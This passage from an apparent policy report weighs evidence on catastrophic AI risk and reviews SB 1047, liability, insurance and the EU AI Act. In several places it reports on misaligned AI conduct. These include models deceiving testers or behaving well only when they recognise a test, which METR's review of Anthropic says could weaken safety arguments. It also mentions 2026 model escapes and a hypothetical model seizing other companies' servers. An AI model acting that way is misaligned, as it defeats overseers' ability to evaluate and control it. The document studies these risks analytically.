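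These results refute the claim that only a fringe takes the danger seriously. A median of 5 percent for an outcome as bad as human extinction is remarkable among people who are building the technology. But the figures are a poor basis for a cost-benefit calculation. Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 responded. A more serious problem is that one group gave a median of 10 percent for catastrophe through loss of control, while another gave 5 percent for AI catastrophe of any kind. The second category includes the first, so its median should be at least as high. Evidently many respondents did not have a settled estimate, and the wording affected the number they gave.

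In the illustration above, whether someone would favour the rules depends mostly on how great they already think the risk is. An average worried forecaster from the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study would want the rules even if they removed only one fiftieth of the risk. An average sceptic would reject them even if they removed all of it, unless the sceptic valued avoiding the end of humanity at much more than $50 trillion.

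The 2023 survey also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Many researchers who saw a real chance of disaster evidently did not want progress to slow. But about 70 percent wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety.

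All these surveys are out of date, since they came before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Their participants also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI reached that level in 2025. This gives less reason to trust the sceptics on how fast AI will improve, but they could still be right about extinction.

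People who were already alarmed about AI have become more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, who now expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees "a reasonable chance" that a disaster with mass deaths or the overthrow of a government could come within six months. This view is unusual even within the AI safety community, where most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. The community is also small and its members know one another, so similar warnings from them are not really independent evidence.

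### LeCun's case for calm

LeCun has called the 2026 escapes preventable engineering failures. This view reflects his broader argument that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, do not gain a good understanding of the physical world or an ability to plan. He thinks making them bigger will not fix the problem, so an AI system as intelligent as a person would need a different design, which nobody has yet built. He has compared rules for superhuman AI to rules written in 1925 for crossing the Atlantic at nearly the speed of sound.

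He has also proposed a way to make the later systems safe. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest "cost". The designers would fix part of this cost permanently, so that the machine could not learn to get around it. They might, for example, assign a very high cost to injuring a person.

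If LeCun is right, strict rules on current models would burden the wrong technology. However, language models have kept improving at mathematics, programming and long tasks, which has weakened his strongest claim, that they would soon stall. His weaker claim, that they are a slow and limited route to human-level intelligence, could still be true. Even so, an AI system does not need human-level intelligence to do serious damage. One that is excellent at finding software flaws and poor at everything else could help shut down a hospital.

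A fixed cost function would not solve the safety problem by itself. The designers would still have to describe harm correctly in advance, and a machine can easily learn something other than what they meant, as the agent that looked for a coin in the wrong place shows. LeCun's comparison with aircraft also slightly weakens his argument, because governments regulated aircraft in the 1920s, long before jets, and adapted the rules as the machines changed.

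### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if the technology keeps improving. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish between what an AI model can do in a test and the power it has in the world. Organisations have to find a use for a new technology, retrain staff and rearrange their work around it, which takes time.

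Their position has since developed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out its views. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will be limited by how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI may well discover promising drugs faster, but each drug still needs years of clinical trials. They accuse many AI executives of ignoring such obstacles, and add that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing the technology as the main way to keep people safe.

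Kapoor and colleagues want policy to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand attacks and recover from failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives the example of someone asking a model to write a persuasive email. The model cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan it for suspicious links and a bank can delay an unusual payment. These defences work whichever model the criminal used, including an open-weight model that no regulator can recall. Bengio and colleagues also discuss resilience at length, because they expect safeguards on models to fail sometimes. The two groups differ mainly over how much to rely on resilience.

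This is a stronger argument against strict rules than LeCun's, because it does not depend on AI remaining weak. Its main weakness is that institutions slow down some users much more than others. A hospital has to approve an AI system before its doctors use it, but a criminal can use one to attack the hospital's network without anyone's approval. Resilience also works better against fraud than against an engineered virus, which could kill many people before a health service could respond.

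AI companies are also adopting AI very quickly. Staff at Anthropic who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Such self-reports often overstate the gains. But if AI does begin to improve itself, it will do so first inside a few companies that have strong reasons to remove obstacles.

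Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI is improving much faster at tasks with a checkable result, such as passing a test or making a program run, than at open-ended work. In their first trials, AI agents attempted open-ended research on AI, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed rests on well-specified tests, so it does not contradict their view. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials with newer models, and a run of accepted papers would count strongly against their position.

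### METR's October 2026 review

Both sides can use METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues based the review only on the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments.

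Sceptics think it matters that METR reached this conclusion. The organisation exists largely because its staff worry about AI catastrophes, and it had seen material that the public had not. If even METR thinks the danger from the most capable models of July 2026 was low, they argue, the case for emergency measures against those models is weak.

Supporters of strict rules can point out that the reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

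The structure of Anthropic's argument helps to explain these doubts. Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. On their own, two of these show only that such a failure is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they do not all fail for the same reason, but a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine more than one at once.

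In March 2026 METR (2026) judged the risk from an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. By October the rating had risen to "low". Even the low end of METR's November estimate puts Anthropic's progress at 1.5 times its earlier rate, so an argument that relies on the models' limited abilities may not hold for long. The review is therefore good evidence against panic about the July models, but it does little to show that their successors will be safe.

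Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic at all, since METR depends on the company for access. Six METR staff will now have access similar to that of employees. This should produce better evidence, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

### Facts, and how to act without them

Much of the dispute is about factual questions, such as whether language models can reach human-level intelligence, whether a novice with a chatbot could make a biological weapon, and how fast AI research will speed up once AI does most of it. Experiments and experience should narrow these disagreements, and to some extent they already have. Kapoor and colleagues now study self-improving AI directly, and companies can now show with evidence rather than theory that models can deceive their testers.

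But evidence may narrow the gap only slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the 22 participants in its smaller study to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the worried and the sceptical. Yet over the next thousand years, the worried put the chance of AI doing very severe harm to humanity at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. The two groups disagreed more about how quickly the world could change and how well people would adapt than about whether AI could be disastrous.

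Two legislators who both put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent could still disagree about the law. One might demand licences because the loss would be permanent and the people at risk never consented to it. The other might refuse because the burdens of a licensing system are certain and would fall partly on patients waiting for new treatments. They differ over who should have to prove their case and how much weight to give a small chance of an extreme loss, and more evidence would not settle that.

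Whether a given rule would reduce the risk is also a factual question, and researchers have studied it far less than the danger itself. Kapoor and colleagues are doubtful about restricting models, partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. If a few companies could keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves for several years, restricting those companies would look more useful.

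The sceptics are right that nobody has shown that any existing model could cause a catastrophe by itself, but so are the supporters of regulation when they say the tests are too weak to give early warning of one that could. Together, these points undermine the advice to wait for better evidence, though they do not justify every strict rule. METR found that much of the material Anthropic withheld from its November report could support several interpretations, which is a reason to let more experts see it. Developers hold most of the relevant information, so governments that wait without requiring disclosure may know little more in two years than they do now.

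## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and liability for catastrophic harm

A government that does not know how dangerous frontier models are can let developers judge the risk and make them pay if they get it wrong. This kind of liability was central to SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to an online encyclopedia, the Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By Newsom's count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the bill would have had effects far beyond the state.

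### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $1 million adapting another company's model would therefore have had no duties as a developer. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but could not have lowered the dollar amounts.

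The bill also gave the original developer duties for modified copies of its model. Read literally, though, the bill's definition of those copies included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting error, since people can remove a model's safeguards for far less.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
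- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

SB 1047 would not have held a developer responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. This exception put the idea of marginal risk into the bill.

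| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt and publish a safety protocol |
| Before release, or internal use beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards |
| Every year | Review the protocol, hire an outside auditor (from 2026), and send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior executive |
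| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |

The safety protocol had to describe the developer's tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer could remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the published version, but the attorney general could demand the full text. A shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

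SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it internally for ordinary work, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves and would not have needed permission to release a model.

The attorney general could seek a fine from a developer only if a breach had killed or injured someone, harmed property, involved theft or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first breach and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also claim damages and ask a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the amended bill as allowing suits only after critical harm had occurred or become imminent, but in the final text that limit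 applied to fines, not court orders.

The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers and let courts make affiliated companies pay if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability.

### The August amendments

Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors. The amendments removed a clause that had executives certify compliance under penalty of perjury. They abolished a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. They ended fines for breaches that caused neither harm nor imminent danger. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The amendments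 also added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

Several of these changes matched requests that Anthropic (2024) had made in a July letter. The company said its own safety policy had proved ambiguous when staff first applied it to a product, so state officials who had never built frontier models could easily write the wrong rules. It wanted companies to write their own protocols. The state would step in only to punish false statements, to act against imminent catastrophic risks, or, after a catastrophe, to determine whether a poor protocol had contributed to it.

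Wiener kept some provisions that Anthropic wanted to change, such as the 72-hour deadline and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who might be training a covered model. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) still objected to parts of the auditing rules but said the bill created "real incentives" to consider foreseeable risks. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

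### Supporters and opponents

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" in their *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024). They pointed out that it did not require licenses, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not hold them strictly liable even for a catastrophe. They added that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should have no problem being held accountable for them. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because companies would have had to pay for audits and lawyers even if the risks were imaginary.

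Bengio said in Fortune that legal duties would put careful and careless companies on an equal footing. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, although some of their employers opposed it. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

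The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up, World Labs, had funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, so liability for misuse would make developers defensive. She also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would frighten programmers away from open models, which university research depends on. Bengio correctly replied that the bill's shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception meant for open-source developers. Li could still reasonably worry that large companies would stop publishing their models' weights if they remained liable for what others did with them.

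Ng, writing in TIME, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, so Ng thought the law should regulate the finished product. Anthropic had already answered a similar argument about laptops by saying that a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent a terrorist from using its product, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse. This answer is good for closed models but weaker for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. The final bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee.

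LeCun, then at Meta, thought many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He said they were inexperienced and overestimated how far ahead their employers were, though this could hardly apply to Hinton, one of those supporters. The Nation (2024) also quotes his warning that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die".

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed case against the bill, though it addressed the text before the August amendments. The firm noted that training computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so thresholds meant for the largest companies would soon apply to start-ups. It also argued that software developers had little liability under existing law, because contracts with their customers usually governed claims for financial loss. This reasonably describes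 disputes between a company and its customers, but the victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer.

OpenAI (2024) objected mainly that regulation should come from the federal government rather than the state. It wrote that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, for which federal agencies have the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The professors had answered in their letter that Congress was deadlocked and that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

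### The veto

Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' main claims. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill would burden large models doing harmless work, because it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

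Newsom's criticism of the threshold has some merit. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million one, so the law would still not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. That criticism supports a broader bill, however, while his complaint that the bill regulated harmless uses supports a narrower one or Ng's approach. To address both, the bill would have needed the kind of capability trigger that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had proposed in *Science*.

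Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by the California State Senate. Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill, but it argued that lawmakers need not wait for harms to happen before acting, because simulations, tests and the history of other technologies also count as evidence. In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor law, SB 53, which focuses on disclosure.

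### Negligence, strict liability and proof

The final version of SB 1047 would have based liability on negligence. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, how it compared with similar companies, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A developer that did well on these factors would probably have owed no damages, even after a disaster.

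Strict liability would make the developer pay in either case, so the developer would have to weigh even the decisions that courts find hard to judge. A judge can see that a company skipped a standard test or ignored a warning from its staff, but will struggle to decide whether it should have built a less capable model or waited six months. But developers would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. If a model speeds up cancer research, most of the gain goes to patients, so a strictly liable developer may hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

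Negligence and strict liability both require someone to connect the harm to the developer. Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a power grid and cause $600 million of damage. In a negligence case, the state would have to show that the attackers used this particular model, that it made a real difference to the attack, that the developer was careless, and that proper care would have prevented the damage. Strict liability removes only the last two requirements. The developer of a closed model may have a record of the attackers' requests, but there may be no record if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

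The developer would also argue that the criminals were responsible. American courts often accept this defence, but much less readily when the crime was foreseeable. A developer whose own tests had shown a risk of attacks on power grids would struggle to argue that this one was unforeseeable. SB 1047 would have made such evidence more likely to exist, because it required developers to keep detailed test results and to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced to it. According to Calvin, the bill kept the ordinary rule on causation, so the developer would not have been liable if its model had not really helped the attackers.

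### When the developer cannot pay

Liability can prevent harm only if the prospect of paying changes what a company does beforehand, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society should want the company to buy a $30 million safeguard that would remove the risk.

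But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million. It saves $20 million by skipping the safeguard and accepting a small chance of bankruptcy. Only a company worth more than $30 billion would have a financial reason to buy the safeguard. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect the full amount.

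Making the company strictly liable would not solve this, and can even make it worse. A cheaper safeguard might cost $8 million and halve the risk. Under negligence, a company that installs it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so it spends $8 million to avoid $10 million of expected liability. Under strict liability, the company would still face $5 million of expected liability. The safeguard would then save it only $5 million, less than the $8 million cost, so the company would have a financial reason not to install it.

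The leading developers are now worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but they might still be unable to pay for $100 billion of harm. Much of their value rests on expected future profits, which could disappear after a disaster, and shareholders lose no more than they invested. No developer could pay for several trillion dollars of harm, and after human extinction there would be no court to hear the case.

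SB 1047 would have done little about this problem. It would have stopped companies from hiding assets in affiliates, but it would not have required them to have enough money to pay damages. The fines would have deterred little either, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $10,000.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company's model caused a harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would make the company pay for the catastrophe it had risked. For example, if a model tried to seize control of other companies' servers and did $20 million of damage before engineers stopped it, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages, an extra sum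 meant to punish and deter.

In the example above, the company's expected liability is $90 million too low. If there is a 5 percent chance of a near miss like this, punitive damages of $1.8 billion would close the gap, because 5 percent of $1.8 billion is $90 million. The company could pay that, so the threat is credible. The method works only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes. Otherwise, the company will spend its money on avoiding near misses instead of catastrophes.

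American law is a serious obstacle. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Nine times $20 million is $180 million, which adds only $9 million to the company's expected liability and brings the total, including compensation, to about $20 million. The company would still skip the $30 million safeguard. SB 1047 allowed punitive damages, but only under California's existing rule, which requires clear proof of malice, fraud or oppression, so a merely careless developer would not have paid them.

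Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of money directly. If the company had to insure itself for the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million. If the insurer could verify that the company had installed the $30 million safeguard, it would charge almost nothing for this risk, and the company would save about $70 million after paying for the safeguard. But an insurer that could not tell safe developers from unsafe ones would charge them all the same premium. The company would then have even less reason to be careful, because the insurer would pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard.

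Whether insurance makes an industry safer therefore depends on what insurers do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares cases in which insurers reduced risk with cases in which they failed to. Good insurers inspect their customers, make cover conditional on safe practices, pay for safety research and sometimes lobby for stricter rules. Bad ones underprice cover to win customers, accept paperwork as proof of safety, or help their customers hide information. Trout argues that insurers can contribute most when an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people who are not the company's customers. Those people cannot punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can when a product is faulty.

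The frontier AI industry fits this description. Trout finds that competition pushes its companies to neglect safety and that many of its founders are probably overconfident. But he expects insurance to help only if governments design the market carefully. He recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, provided by a single specialised insurer that the main developers would ideally own jointly. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, and each owner would have a reason to monitor the others because it would share the cost of their accidents. He would not let developers use insurers they own alone, because they would be insuring themselves with their own money. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

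### Objections to relying on liability

Li's fear that liability would chill research was exaggerated as a criticism of SB 1047, since she acknowledged that university models fell below the bill's threshold. She worried that better public funding would one day take them above it. Liability poses a harder problem for companies' own research, because test results that reveal a danger can be used against the developer in court, so its lawyers may prefer not to run the tests. SB 1047 addressed this by making the tests compulsory and counting thorough investigation in the developer's favour. Andreessen Horowitz expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable risk, which would obscure the important ones.

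Another objection is that nobody can insure these risks. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and one faulty model could cause losses in thousands of places at once, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. Since January 2026, standard American policy wordings have let insurers exclude harm from generative AI altogether.

Supporters of insurance point to nuclear power, where American law requires reactor owners to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The two layers cover about $16 billion, and the law caps the owners' liability at roughly that amount. This shows that insurers can cover a rare and frightening risk for which they have few past losses. But $16 billion is less than a sixth of the harm in the example, and the public would bear most of the rest. If no insurer will cover a developer at any price, the public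 carries the risk without being paid for it.

The most serious objection is that liability applies only after the harm, which is why Hinton now prefers approval before release. Defenders reply that the threat of having to pay makes developers careful in advance, as it does drivers. That holds for a developer that believes its model might be dangerous and has the money to pay, but one that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million will see hardly any threat. Most of the people in peril would be outside the company, yet Anthropic's July letter acknowledged that its plan would let sceptics choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

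Liability is therefore much better suited to harms that a developer could pay for, such as a cyberattack that costs a few hundred million dollars, than to the catastrophes that worry Bengio and Hinton most. Liability costs little when nothing goes wrong and does not require officials to know the right precautions. If the harm could exceed what any company or insurer could pay, a government has to act before the release or accept that the developer is risking losses that other people would bear.

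### Liability law in 2026

No American law specifically makes frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm. SB 53 sets fines for breaking its disclosure rules but creates no new liability for disasters, so victims would have to rely on ordinary law. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products, but it has not become law.

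Some of SB 1047's supporters have also backed a bill that would have limited developers' liability. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig endorsed California's SB 813 in an *Open Letter*, praising its ability to adapt as the technology changed. In its original form, the bill gave developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified their models. The defence would reward companies for submitting to outside checks, but victims would lose part of their claim if the checks were poor.

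Europe has gone further on ordinary harms. A revised EU directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. Victims must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a power company whose network failed could not. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI and negligence in 2025.

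The American lawsuits so far concern harm to individuals. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and was willing to treat the app as a product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the product. Courts can use such cases to decide whether a chatbot is a product and how far a developer must foresee its users' actions. The companies can afford to pay these families, so the cases do not test what happens when a developer cannot pay for the harm.

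## The EU's rules for the largest models and the cost to innovation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the largest models to look for serious dangers before they sell them. Unlike liability, which makes developers pay after a disaster, the Act allows fines for neglecting this duty even if nobody is harmed. It also covers everyday uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Opponents of strict regulation, including those outside Europe, often cite the EU as proof that such rules drive innovation away.

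### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the Act's two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises these models.

| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model "with systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | More than 10^23 operations in training, and able to produce language, or images or video from text | More than 10^25 operations in training |
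| Duties | Keep technical documents for the AI Office, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | All of these, and also notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft |

"Systemic risk" means, roughly, a danger of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, but may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, also lets officials designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of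 the most advanced models. This partly addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models.

The rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork at the lower level but must meet all the duties at the upper one. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

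The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

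The Act does not require a licence to release a model, but the Commission can order companies to withdraw a model that it considers too dangerous.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake each chaired one of the three working groups behind the chapter on safety and security.

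The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a process that resembles the safety cases Bengio proposed in *Science* in 2024. A developer first writes a general framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each. Before releasing a model, it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If it judges any of these risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The chapter also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully.

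CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged these practices far more rigorous than what companies were doing at the time, but found two weaknesses. First, developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they have to decide in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release. Second, they have to publish summaries of their assessments only in limited circumstances, so outsiders have little chance to check them. The first weakness is more serious, because Bengio and his co-authors had wanted governments to set the limits.

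Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the law, which reduces their paperwork. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

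Meta refused to sign the European Commission's AI Code, arguing that it would hold back new technology and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission has told them to expect closer scrutiny (Euronews, 2025).

### The trouble with 10^25

The nine experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted from the start that the threshold would last. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that it will cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

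As a rough calculation, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^25 operations would take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, and cost about €14 million. Salaries and failed experiments would add a lot to that. Still, a company far smaller than OpenAI could afford it, and more companies will be able to every year as chips get cheaper.

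The threshold also misses some strong models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. Six times the product of these two numbers, a standard approximation of training compute, is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that convinced many people in January 2025 that China had nearly caught up. The Commission could have designated such a model, but only after someone had noticed its capabilities.

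The experts suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, adding tests of capability, and announcing that the AI Office would focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. Raising the threshold to 10^26, the level in SB 1047, would spare smaller companies but leave more models like V3 below it. The law's threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. Compute remains useful as a first filter but is much less useful as the final test, and a regulator that wants a better test needs staff who can judge what a model can do.

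### How rules could reduce innovation

Much of the cost of complying with the rules is fixed. A developer needs lawyers, testers and security staff whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose compliance costs €5 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of a €5 billion annual budget, but 10 percent of a €50 million one, perhaps the salaries of a whole research team. A rule that applied equally to both companies would therefore give the larger one an advantage, whatever its purpose, and this adds to the suspicion that large companies welcome regulation because it disadvantages smaller rivals.

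A threshold can protect smaller companies, but it also gives firms just below it a reason not to grow. France imposes extra labour rules on companies with at least 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that companies just under that size were markedly less likely to innovate, apparently because they did not want to grow past it, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation in the French economy by more than 5 percent. An AI developer might similarly keep a training run just below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Since the leading companies already train far above that level, this would mostly affect their challengers.

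The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost is a poor guide to the cost of its rules for the largest models. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels institute whose cost figures the think tank had used, objected that the estimate ignored how much of the required work careful companies already did. The estimate also concerned the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and was made before the draft included duties for general-purpose models.

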